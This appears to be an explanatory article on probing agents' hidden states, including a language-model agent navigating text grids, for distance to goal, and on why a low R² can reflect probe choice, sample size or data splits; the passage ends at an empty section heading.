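# Probing agents for distance to goal and interpreting a low R-squared

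## Agents, hidden states and probes

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds between its input and its output. A researcher runs the network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small second model, the probe, to predict a known quantity from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the numbers contained information about that quantity. The technique developed in the study of language-processing networks, where the quantity was often a grammatical property such as a word's part of speech. Researchers have since applied it to agents, which are systems that act in an environment one step at a time. For an agent that moves through a maze or a house toward a goal, an obvious quantity to try is the distance to the goal.

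The usual score for a distance probe is R², the share of the variation in distance that the probe predicts. Whether a low R² supports the conclusion that the agent has no internal model of its surroundings and relies on something cruder depends on exactly what the probe measured.

### Agents and their hidden states

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward under its policy, with each reward multiplied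 by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every further step of delay. The optimal value is the value under the best possible policy. Agents rarely have access to true values, but many compute an estimate that improves with training.

Many of the navigating agents that researchers have probed are recurrent networks, which carry a block of numbers forward from each step to the next. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained one to cross simulated replicas of real houses without any vision. At step t the network takes in an observation $o_t$ of seven numbers (three coordinates for the goal, three for the agent, and the agent's heading) and combines it with the memory left over from the step before:

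$$h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1})$$

The policy then uses the new memory $h_t$ to choose one of four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop. The memory consists of 3,072 numbers and is this agent's hidden state. "Hidden state" is the general name for what a network computes between input and output. The agent depends heavily on this memory. It reached the goal in about 95% of episodes in unfamiliar houses, but in almost none when the researchers wiped the memory before every step.

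A sighted agent can have much the same architecture. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) studied agents in which separate components encode the camera image and the goal, and both feed a recurrent layer of 512 units. One linear layer maps the recurrent layer's hidden state to the policy, and another maps it to the value estimate.

A language model can also serve as the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text, with one symbol per cell for a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. The model reasons in writing and then outputs UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. It is a transformer, a network that splits text into tokens (here, each grid cell is one token) and passes them through a stack of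 layers. Each token position has a list of numbers, 2,880 of them in this model, and each layer adds to that list. The list is called the residual stream, and it is the transformer's hidden state. There is a different hidden state for each layer and token position, so a researcher has to choose which ones to probe.

The policy is harder to measure in such an agent. Once GPT-OSS-20B has finished reasoning, it assigns its chosen move a probability close to 1, whether or not a second run would have led to the same move. Arghal and colleagues therefore ran the agent ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each action in each cell. A standard language model also has no output for value, so any estimate of how good a position is would have to be encoded, unlabelled, somewhere in the hidden state.

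### How a probe reads a hidden state

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

$$\hat{d} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + b$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the predicted distance, and the label is the true distance, which the researcher works out separately. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimize the squared errors, and the agent stays frozen.

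Take an agent in a corridor of five cells with the goal at one end, and suppose its hidden state has just two units:

| Distance to goal | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 1 tracks distance too coarsely to distinguish some neighbouring cells, and unit 2 only alternates, so neither gives the distance by itself. But a linear probe with weights 2 and −1 and constant 1 recovers it exactly. Probes are good at finding information spread over several units in this way, which inspecting the units one at a time would probably miss.

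R² compares the probe's errors with those of a trivial competitor that always guesses the mean distance $\bar{d}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat{d}_i)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

An R² of 1 means the probe makes no errors, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the mean. The mean distance in the corridor is 2, and predicting 2 everywhere gives squared errors that add up to 10. The probe above has no errors, so its R² is 1. A linear probe that uses only unit 1 cannot distinguish distance 3 from 2, or 1 from 0. Its squared errors add up to at least about 1.07, so its R² is at most about 0.89.

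A linear probe can fail completely even when the hidden state determines the distance. Suppose the two units instead take the values (4, 1), (1, −2), (0, 0), (1, 2) and (4, −1) at distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every pair is different, so the distance can be recovered from the hidden state, but the best linear formula is a constant guess of 2, and R² is exactly 0. An MLP probe, which is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron), can fit all five points. However, with so few points it could fit almost any labels, which is why researchers score probes on data held back from training. This toy case skips that step.

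Researchers have used probes of both types on navigating agents for about a decade. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), a linear classifier predicted a recurrent agent's position in a maze from its hidden state with 87.8% accuracy. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) used an MLP probe with 256 hidden units to classify the goal's direction into 16 bins and its distance into 22. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether their blind agent's last move had ended in a collision. It was 98% accurate on held-out data, although the agent has no collision sensor and can only infer a collision from having moved less than it should.

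### Why researchers look for distance

Distance matters to a navigating agent because, under common reward schemes, it fixes the optimal value. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing before, and that its actions have predictable results. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives the relation:

$$V^* = \gamma^{d}$$

Here $V^*$ is the optimal value and $d$ is the shortest-path distance, the fewest steps from agent to goal with walls taken into account. With γ at 0.9, the optimal value is 0.9 one step from the goal, about 0.35 at ten steps and about 0.12 at twenty. Each extra step lowers the value, so the distance can be calculated from the value and γ by taking a logarithm. *GTRL* (2026), a paper on learning such values from recorded data, accordingly treats optimal value as a monotone (here, decreasing) transformation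 of shortest-path distance.

The relation between value and distance is even simpler when every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, because the optimal value is then minus the shortest-path distance. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) uses this relation to get distances for planning from a learned value function. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of the ball's position is minus the number of strokes remaining.

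This is a reason to expect the hidden state of an agent like Dwivedi and colleagues' to contain something like distance. The agent's value estimate is a linear readout of that state, so if the estimate is accurate, the state must contain a quantity that changes steadily with distance. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, the trained agent's value estimate does rise as the agent approaches the goal. The case is weaker for a language model, which has no value output and was not trained mainly on mazes. Arghal and colleagues hypothesize that the model may encode distance because the optimal value in their grids depends steadily on it and because it is directly relevant to choosing a move.

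### Four claims about distance

"The agent represents its distance to the goal" can mean at least four things, and the evidence needed differs for each.

The weakest claim is that the distance can be computed from the input. A text grid shows every wall, so an ordinary search algorithm can find the shortest path and count its steps. This is a fact about the task and doesn't depend on the agent. The claim is false for some tasks, such as the one given to Wijmans and colleagues' blind agent. That agent always receives its own coordinates and the goal's, which fix the straight-line distance, but in a new house its input reveals nothing about the walls until it has bumped into some of them. The shortest-path distance then can't be computed from the agent's observations alone.

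The distance is decodable from the hidden state if a given kind of probe, trained on some examples, predicts it on others. A claim that it is decodable should name the kind of probe, because the result can depend on it, as in the corridor where a linear probe has an R² of 0. A powerful enough probe can also compute the distance itself, which makes it hard to tell whether the hidden state encodes the distance or only the information needed to compute it. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in a large simulated maze, an MLP probe for distance scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation of the goal, on the goal's two raw coordinates, and on a fixed random scrambling of those coordinates. Any representation that identifies the goal also determines its location, and the probe could learn the rest of the maze during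 training.

An agent may not use the distance to its goal even when a probe can decode that distance from its hidden state. Belinkov (2021) makes this one of the main criticisms of probing in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, and its success does not show that the network's later computations use the same information. The agent uses the distance only if it causally affects the choice of action, and establishing this requires changing the hidden state and observing the result. Dwivedi and colleagues did so with an agent whose sensors supply the distance and direction of the target. When they held six units associated with target distance at their average values, the agent's performance fell drastically.

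That agent also illustrates why using a distance does not require an internal model, meaning stored information about the environment's layout or dynamics that lets the agent work out what its actions lead to. A distance supplied by a sensor can guide an agent that stores no layout, much as calls of "warmer" and "colder" can guide a person to a hidden object. Wijmans and colleagues set a more demanding standard for "maps", by which they mean spatial representations that enable intelligent navigation, such as taking shortcuts. To test for one, they let an agent find its way to a target, copied its final memory into a second agent, and had the second agent make the same trip. The second agent did far better than it would have without the copied memory, and it typically cut out the first agent's detours. A readout of the remaining distance at the end of the first trip could hardly have produced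 these results.

### The argument from a low R²

The inference from a weak probe to a missing internal model runs through three premises:

1. An agent with an internal model of its environment would encode its distance to the goal.
2. If the agent encoded that distance, a linear probe on its hidden state would reach a high R².
3. The R² is low.

The conclusion is that the agent has no internal model. If the premise about probes is true, a low R² means that the agent does not encode distance to the goal. If the premise about agents is also true, it follows that the agent has no internal model. Rejecting this conclusion therefore requires rejecting a premise or questioning the measurement.

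Belinkov notes that researchers commonly read low probing performance as a sign that the property is absent from the representation or not usable there, and quotes two influential examples. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues drew the same conclusion about properties of sentences in 2017, but added in parentheses that a property no classifier can learn to predict may still be encoded, only not in a useful way.

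In a more recent survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give stricter guidance. They write that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it. They count it as an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

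## A measured case in a language-model agent

Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states for the agent's distance to its goal and got an R² between 0.36 and 0.47, so more than half of the variation in distance remained unpredicted. But they also recovered information from the same hidden states that the distance scores alone would not have revealed, including a rough map of the grid and part of the agent's plan.

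*Introducing Project Telos* (2025), a post from the same research project, explains why the group wanted to measure distance. It proposes moving the goal and checking whether the model's encoding of distance shifts too. A shift would be evidence that the model tracks its position relative to the goal. If the encoding doesn't shift, the agent's apparent pursuit of the goal might come from "simpler heuristics". The post also allows that an agent could head for the wrong place while coherently tracking its distance to some other target. A probe trained on distance to the official goal could score badly on such an agent.

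### The grids and the true distances

The grids are square, with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells to a side. Wall density takes six values, from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops). Arghal and colleagues generated ten random grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all. If the agent tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or has made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route requires.

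The agent sees the whole grid at every step. In an earlier version, the researchers hid the parts that the agent had not yet come near, but both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked toward dead ends they had already seen. With full visibility, the agent never has to remember a layout, and every fact a probe might look for is already in the prompt. The probes therefore test which of those facts the model carries forward into the hidden states the researchers read.

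The label for the distance probes is the shortest-path distance, which the researchers computed with the A* search algorithm. A* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore first. Here the estimate is the Manhattan distance, which is the horizontal plus the vertical offset between two cells, ignoring walls. Because this estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* returns a shortest route.

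The agent navigates well, though it makes more mistakes as the task gets harder. On 7×7 grids 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Every move was optimal in open rooms, and about two thirds were in full mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to performance. An agent that relied on a habit such as "go down and to the right" would have done worse after those changes.

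### The distance scores

Arghal and colleagues read the residual stream before and after the model's written reasoning. The "before" reading comes from the last three token positions of the prompt, which contain only formatting tokens that close the prompt, open the next turn, and label the model as the speaker. None of these tokens stands for a grid cell, so any information about the grid at these positions must have come from the model's processing of the earlier text. The "after" reading comes from the corresponding point between the end of the reasoning and the chosen move.

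They trained a linear probe and an MLP probe at each stage and scored them by R² and by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error in steps:

| Probe | Stage | R² | MAE (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Before reasoning | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 0.47 | 3.13 |
| MLP | Before reasoning | 0.40 | 3.16 |
| MLP | After reasoning | 0.36 | 2.67 |

The researchers write that the distance can be decoded to within about three steps, and they do not describe these scores as low. They single out the MLP probe after reasoning as the best result, with an error of 2.67. They interpret the results as showing that the model develops a more accurate representation of the distance as it reasons about the grid and plans its next steps.

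The linear probe supports that reading on both measures, but the MLP probe supports it only on MAE, because its R² fell from 0.40 to 0.36 over the same interval. The result they call the best therefore has the lowest R² of the four. This is possible because R² uses squared errors, so a few large misses can outweigh many small improvements. The ranking of the probes also depends on the measure, since the MLP probe has the smaller average error at both stages and the linear probe has the higher R² at both.

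Even where the scores improve, the cause is uncertain. The model writes out its reasoning between the two readings, and that text may contain a route or a count of steps. The later hidden states could reflect what the model has just written. That would be a real gain in information, but it wouldn't show that the model had worked out the distance before it began to write.

### A map from the same agent

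To find out what else the hidden states contained, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid cell by cell. Each probe takes a hidden state and the coordinates of one cell, and classifies that cell as wall, open, agent, goal, or padding outside the grid. The padding lets one probe work for all five grid sizes. The MLP version has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Running the probe on every coordinate produces a decoded grid, which the researchers call a cognitive map.

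The conference poster by Arghal and colleagues gives the results by grid size. The last two columns below show how often the cell with the highest predicted probability of containing the agent, or the goal, actually contained it.

| Grid size | Cells correct, MLP | Cells correct, linear | Agent's exact cell | Goal's exact cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 83% | 80% |
| 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 45% | 52% |
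| 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 42% | 37% |
| 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 40% | 20% |

A 15×15 grid has 225 cells, so finding the goal exactly in 20% of cases is far better than chance. At every grid size, the most probable cell was on average less than two cells from the true one. However, the MLP probe labelled many wrong cells on 15×15 grids. It found the agent's true cell 72% of the time, but only 12% of the cells it labelled "agent" were correct, which implies about six "agent" labels per grid. There were about twelve "goal" labels per grid.

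The MLP probe decoded walls less well, recovering between 67% and 83% of wall cells, and the researchers conclude that the model does not represent wall positions in detail. Even those percentages probably overstate how well the model represents walls. In the example grid in the prompt, solid wall runs around the whole outer edge. If the test grids share that border, a probe that receives coordinates can label it correctly from the grid's size alone. The inner walls are the ones that make the shortest-path distance differ from the Manhattan distance.

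The 39.1% that the paper gives for the linear probe is the probe's best result, on 15×15 grids; its average over the five sizes is about 29%. The paper takes the gap between the MLP and linear results to suggest that the model encodes its environment non-linearly, but the linear probe could not have drawn an accurate map from any hidden state, however simply the model encoded the grid. It adds a contribution from the hidden state to one from the coordinates, so the hidden state can only raise or lower the score for "wall" by the same amount in every cell. The resulting map has at most one unbroken patch per cell type, with straight edges and no holes, so it can't even reproduce a ring of wall around an open room.

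The poor linear maps don't show whether the model encodes positions linearly. A linear probe trained to output the agent's row and column directly would be a better test. The distance probes avoid this problem because they predict one number per hidden state and need no coordinates. Their linear scores fairly measure what a linear formula could extract, given how the researchers trained it.

The probe's training data also affected the maps. When the researchers trained a separate MLP probe for each grid size, accuracy on 7×7 grids rose from about 72% to 89%. The share of "agent" labels that were correct rose from 20% to 81%, and the share for "goal" rose from 30% to 79%. The agent hadn't changed, so much of the error on small grids came from the general probe. On grids of 11×11 and larger, the specialized probes had about the same overall accuracy as the general one but missed the agent and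 the goal more often.

Layer depth mattered less. On 11×11 grids, probes at layers 7, 15 and 23 had overall accuracies of 71%, 75% and 70%. The researchers used layer 15 for their main analyses.

Reasoning made the map harder to decode, although the researchers report the opposite effect for distance. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The probe's accuracy in locating the agent's cell fell from 85% to 55%, and in locating the goal's cell from 83% to 56%. The researchers suggest that the model moves from a general picture of the grid to the information it needs for choosing a move. If so, the model may keep the distance to the goal, but less of the layout that determines this distance could be decoded from the same positions as reasoning proceeds.

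### Checking the agent's moves against the map

A decoded map is more interesting if it helps explain the agent's actions, including its mistakes. At each step of a run, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from the layer-15 hidden state before reasoning. They placed the agent and the goal in their most probable cells, worked out which moves would be optimal if that map were correct, and compared these with the agent's actual move. The recovery rate is the share of moves that were suboptimal on the real grid but optimal on the decoded one.

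| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The recovery rates average 57.9% over the five sizes. The researchers conclude that a substantial fraction of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than indifference to its goal.

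That conclusion is plausible, but 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would match a wrong map by accident. In an open room with the goal diagonally away from the agent, two of the four moves are optimal, so a map that misplaced the agent or goal for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour would still match many of its errors. The breakdown by wall density is consistent with some accidental matching. Recovery was 88.4% at density 0.2 and fell to 37.4% in full mazes, where walls usually leave only one optimal move. On their poster, Arghal and colleagues add that the maps explain more of the behaviour when they consider the three, five or ten most probable cells for the agent and the goal. Some increase is expected, because with more candidate cells, more moves can count as optimal.

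The table also shows that the agent's moves fitted the real grid at least slightly better than they fitted the decoded map at every size. On 7×7 grids the difference was seven percentage points. An agent relying only on the decoded map would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The agent probably has better information than the probe recovers, either elsewhere in its hidden states or from rereading the prompt while it reasons.

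### Plans

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves. Their probe was a small transformer that read the three token positions and output all ten moves at once, so that it could not build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. They scored it by how often the first $N$ moves were all correct, which random guessing would achieve with probability $0.25^N$.

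The probe predicted a single move correctly about 40% of the time from hidden states before reasoning and more than half the time from those after it, compared with 25% by chance. For longer sequences, the hidden states from before reasoning gave better predictions. Accuracy in both cases stayed above chance for the first several moves and approached zero after about eight. The decoded plans were within one step of the right length at least half the time, but the true lengths averaged about five, so always guessing five might have been almost as accurate.

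Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat on long sequences. An agent in a corridor tends to keep going in the same direction, so a probe that decoded only the next move could repeat it ten times and do much better than $0.25^N$. Predicting all the moves at once doesn't rule this out. The longer sequences are therefore weaker evidence of a plan than their margin over chance suggests. The one-move result is firmer evidence that the hidden states contain information about action.

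### Missing details on distance

Arghal and colleagues report training the plan decoder on 3,000 runs, validating it on 600 and testing it on 300. They give no such split for the distance probes, so it is unclear whether the test grids had also appeared in the probes' training data. They also don't state which layer the distance scores come from (layer 15 is their default elsewhere) or how large the MLP probe was.

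The researchers report the four scores without confidence intervals. The two probes differ by only 0.02 in R² before reasoning, and the MLP probe's R² changes by only 0.04 afterwards, so either difference could be noise. The researchers also do not report scores for each grid size, or a baseline that predicts distance from a covariate such as grid size alone. Larger grids tend to have longer routes, so part of a probe's R² could come from recognizing the size of the grid.

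Some of this should be recoverable from the code, trained distance probes, evaluation results and prepared training data that Arghal and colleagues have released. The instructions include a sample command that trains an MLP distance probe with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units on 7×7 grids, but they don't link it to the published scores.

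## Collecting the data and fitting the probe

Belinkov's survey describes a probe's score as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. The researcher chooses the last two, and a poor choice of either can lower R² even if the agent doesn't change.

The researcher first runs the agent, records its hidden states and computes the true distance to the goal for each one. The researcher then chooses a layer and a token or time step, standardizes the numbers, fits the probe, chooses a penalty on its weights, and finally scores it on held-out data.

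### From episodes to a table

Running, recording and labelling produce a table with one row per recorded step. Each row has p numbers from the hidden state (2,880 for GPT-OSS-20B) and one label, the distance.

A language model's hidden states can be recorded after the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes saving the exact tokens of each run and replaying them through the model to obtain the hidden states.

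Each distance label has to come from the same time step as its hidden state. A recurrent agent's memory $h_t$ includes the observation at step t, but not the result of the action that follows. If a researcher mistakenly pairs $h_t$ with the distance at step t+1, the probe's constant absorbs the difference as long as the agent always moves one step closer to the goal. But if the agent sometimes turns on the spot or takes a detour, the mismatch adds error that no choice of weights can remove. Probing at several time offsets is one way to catch this mistake. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used a separate decoder for each offset between a recurrent agent's hidden state and the position to be predicted.

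### Choosing the layer and position

In a standard language model, each token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A text grid lists its rows from top to bottom, so if the goal is in a lower row than the agent, the hidden state at the agent's cell cannot depend on the goal's location. A probe that reads that position will get a low R² for distance even if the model computes the distance perfectly a few tokens later.

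Arghal and colleagues read the last positions of the prompt, and a good reason to do so is that these positions come after the whole grid. But the model might not move the information there. It could leave the goal's location at the grid's tokens and look it up during its written reasoning, in which case the last positions might contain very little about distance.

The choice of layer raises a similar problem, because early layers may not have computed the distance yet and late layers may have replaced it with features used to predict the next token. Arghal and colleagues trained map probes on 11×11 grids and found information about the goal already at layer 7. The probe's "agent" and "goal" labels became more precise by layer 15 and less precise by layer 23. They suggest that later layers transform the spatial information to compute other features. Overall map accuracy was similar at all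 three layers, but a distance probe's scores might vary more.

The usual remedy is to probe several places. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* probes layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of a 40-layer model after 1, 3, 5 and 10 of the agent's turns, for a total of sixteen combinations. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that one scores well by luck, so researchers should choose among them using validation data and keep the test data for the final score. For a recurrent agent, which has no token positions, the time step matters in much the same way. Early in an episode the blind agent has touched few walls, so a low R² may only mean that it has not explored enough.

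### Ridge regression

Standardizing means subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both computed on the training data alone. This matters for ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A unit whose values vary only between 0 and 0.01 needs a large weight to affect the prediction, so without standardizing, ridge regression would penalize its weight more just because of the unit's scale. Standardizing doesn't change the predictions of ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared error alone.

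A ridge probe minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - w^\top h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2$$

over the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Here n is the number of training rows, and λ, the penalty, sets how much a large weight costs. The constant is free. If H is the table of standardized hidden states, with one row per step, the solution is

$$\hat{w} = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top d, \qquad \hat{b} = \bar{d}$$

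where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar{d}$ is the mean distance in the training data. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares, provided that the inverse exists. It doesn't exist when there are fewer rows than units, or when some units never change. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* gives this as a reason for using ridge, since some of its agent's 512 units stayed inactive for entire episodes. Any positive λ makes the inverse exist.

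With a single standardized unit, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by n/(n + λ). If the unit tracks distance perfectly and λ is 100, a probe fitted on 3,200 rows has 97% of the correct weight and an R² of 0.999. With only 100 rows, the weight falls to half its correct value and R² to 0.75, even though the unit still determines the distance exactly.

With many units, the shrinkage depends on direction. The principal components of the hidden states are uncorrelated directions of variation, ordered from most variation to least. Along a component whose squared values add up to s, ridge with penalty λ multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). This hardly changes the coefficient when s is much larger than λ, and shrinks it almost to zero when s is much smaller. If an agent encodes distance in a component with little variation, a ridge probe with a large penalty can therefore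 have a low R².

### How too little data hides a linear signal

Suppose the distance really is a linear function of the hidden state plus some noise. The probe still has to estimate p weights from n samples, and its mistakes add to the error on new data. For ordinary least squares with independent samples and Gaussian features, meaning hidden states that follow a multivariate normal distribution, the expected squared error on a new sample is

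$$\sigma^2 \left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The formula requires n to be greater than p + 1.

The formula follows from a result in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017), which divides the prediction error into three terms. The noise contributes σ². Uncertainty about the weights adds σ²p/n for new labels at the training points, and another (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) because the test points are new as well. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short direct proof that the error beyond the noise is σ²p/(n − p − 1).

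Dividing by the variance of the distance turns the error into an R²:

$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} \approx 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{true}})\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

The true R² is what the best linear probe would score with unlimited training data. The table below is for a true R² of 0.8 and a hidden state of 2,880 numbers. The ridge column uses a corresponding formula from Tipton's *Designing for Prediction* (2026) for uncorrelated features, a signal spread evenly over all of them, and the best possible penalty.

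| Independent training samples | Held-out R², least squares | Held-out R², ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No unique solution | 0.21 |
| 3,000 | −4.0 | 0.50 |
| 4,400 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 30,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

At 3,000 samples, the least-squares probe does far worse than always guessing the mean, even though a linear readout could explain four fifths of the variation in distance. The probe needs about 3,600 samples to reach an R² of 0. A smaller hidden state would require much less data. With 512 units, 3,000 samples would give an R² of about 0.76.

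The least-squares score in the 4,400 row matches the 0.42 that Arghal and colleagues' linear probe scored before reasoning. A probe can therefore score 0.42 on a hidden state with a true linear R² of 0.8, and ruling this out requires the sample size. Arghal and colleagues don't report how many samples their distance probes had, so the match isn't evidence that a shortage of data produced their result. They also trained their map probes by gradient descent with weight decay, which restrains the weights much as ridge does. If they trained the distance probes the same way, the least-squares column doesn't apply to them.

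Ridge helps because it makes the weights much less sensitive to the particular sample, though somewhat less accurate on average. Tipton expresses this as an effective number of parameters, the sum of the factors s/(s + λ) over all components. In the 3,000-sample row, the best penalty is 720 and the effective number is about 1,800 instead of 2,880. Tipton also gives an example with real data, using 600 measurements of smartphone use to predict how sociable 620 people are. Least squares had a held-out R² of −155, and ridge had 0.051.

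Ridge does not remove the problem, though. With all 1,821 measurements in the smartphone data, Tipton estimates a true R² of about 0.22, but the ridge model scored 0.088. On this account, a held-out score depends partly on the size of the study and shouldn't be used as a measure of how strong the underlying relationship is.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian, and extreme values make the error larger than the formula predicts. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations, the formula was very accurate for Gaussian and uniform features but underestimated the error for heavy-tailed ones. Tipton accounts for this with an efficiency factor that falls below 1 when a few samples lie far from the rest. With a factor of 0.5, the least-squares score for 10,000 samples in the table would drop from 0.72 to about 0.64.

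Another way to need less data is to reduce the hidden state before fitting. *MotionMEM* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes probes that use only the first 64 principal components of each hidden state. This could discard information about distance in the remaining components. Sudjianto and Burakov derive when a reduction chosen without looking at the labels improves the probe. In the example above, with 10,000 samples, reducing 2,880 numbers to 64 improves a least-squares probe if the discarded part accounts for less than about 8% of the variation in distance. With 30,000 samples, the limit is about 2%.

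### Why steps are not independent samples

All these formulas assume independent samples, but the steps of an episode are not independent. Between consecutive steps, the agent barely moves, its memory barely changes, and the distance changes by about 1. So a thousand steps from ten episodes contain much less information than one step from each of a thousand episodes.

Exact repetition is the extreme case. If a table's 30,000 rows are 3,000 distinct rows repeated ten times each, least squares finds the same weights as it would from the 3,000 alone. The expected R² on new samples is then −4.0, instead of the 0.78 expected with 30,000 independent rows.

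Something close to this can happen with a language-model agent. Arghal and colleagues' prompt contains only the instructions and the current grid, so when repeated runs pass through the same cell of the same grid, the hidden states before reasoning are identical, apart from rounding. All the runs on a grid share at least the starting cell. Such a dataset can therefore have far more rows than distinct situations, and it has fewer distinct layouts than situations.

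### Splitting by row, episode or maze

The same repetition can also push a score up, depending on how the researcher chooses the held-out data.

| Unit of the split | What the probe meets at test time | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Other steps from the same episodes | Can the probe fill in distances between steps it has seen? |
| Episode | New episodes, possibly in familiar mazes | Can it predict distance on a new trip through a known maze? |
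| Maze | Mazes absent from its training data | Does one formula for distance work across layouts? |

If we hold out a random fifth of the 30,000 copied rows, almost every test row has a copy in the training data, so the test score is about the same as the training score. With 3,000 distinct samples and 2,880 weights, least squares fits the training data almost perfectly, and the R² is about 0.99. The same probe would score far below 0 on new situations.

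*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) had a milder version of this problem when probing a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The paper first split its data by video frame and got an R² of about 0.86 for velocity. It traced that result entirely to neighbouring frames on both sides of the split, called it spurious, and switched to splitting by episode. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives the same reason for holding out whole episodes.

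The choice of split doesn't always matter. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026), a ridge probe for position had an R² of about 0.998 with a random split of rows, and between 0.9975 and 0.9979 on trajectories left out of training entirely. This is probably because the model encoded position in the same way in every trajectory, so the probe had little to gain from seeing neighbouring steps. The 16,000 training rows were also more than enough for such a clear signal.

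Splitting by episode still leaves familiar environments in the test data. *LeHami* (2026), a paper on world models of pendulums, describes a split in which each episode appears in only one set, but every rod length appears in the training, validation and test data. This split is suitable for testing on new swings of known pendulums. The equivalent for a navigating agent would be new trips through known mazes, where a probe can succeed by identifying the agent's location and using the distance to the goal it learned for that location.

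To claim that an agent encodes distance in general, a researcher needs to hold out whole mazes. This is the most demanding test, and it will often give the lowest R². *Disentangling Task Difficulty* does the equivalent for its agents by keeping all runs of a task in the same fold of the data. If a probe scores well on new episodes but badly on new mazes, the agent may be encoding its location, or encoding distance differently in each maze. The probe may also have seen too few mazes to learn a formula that works across them.

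*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* instead splits each episode by time, training on the first 75% of steps and testing on the last 25%. This is a reasonable way to limit leakage between neighbouring steps when decoding position in an arena, but it would be a poor choice for distance to a goal. If an agent started 40 steps from the goal and walked straight to it, the probe would train on distances from 40 down to about 11 and be tested only on smaller ones. A low R² could then come from the probe's failure to extrapolate.

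### Selecting the penalty

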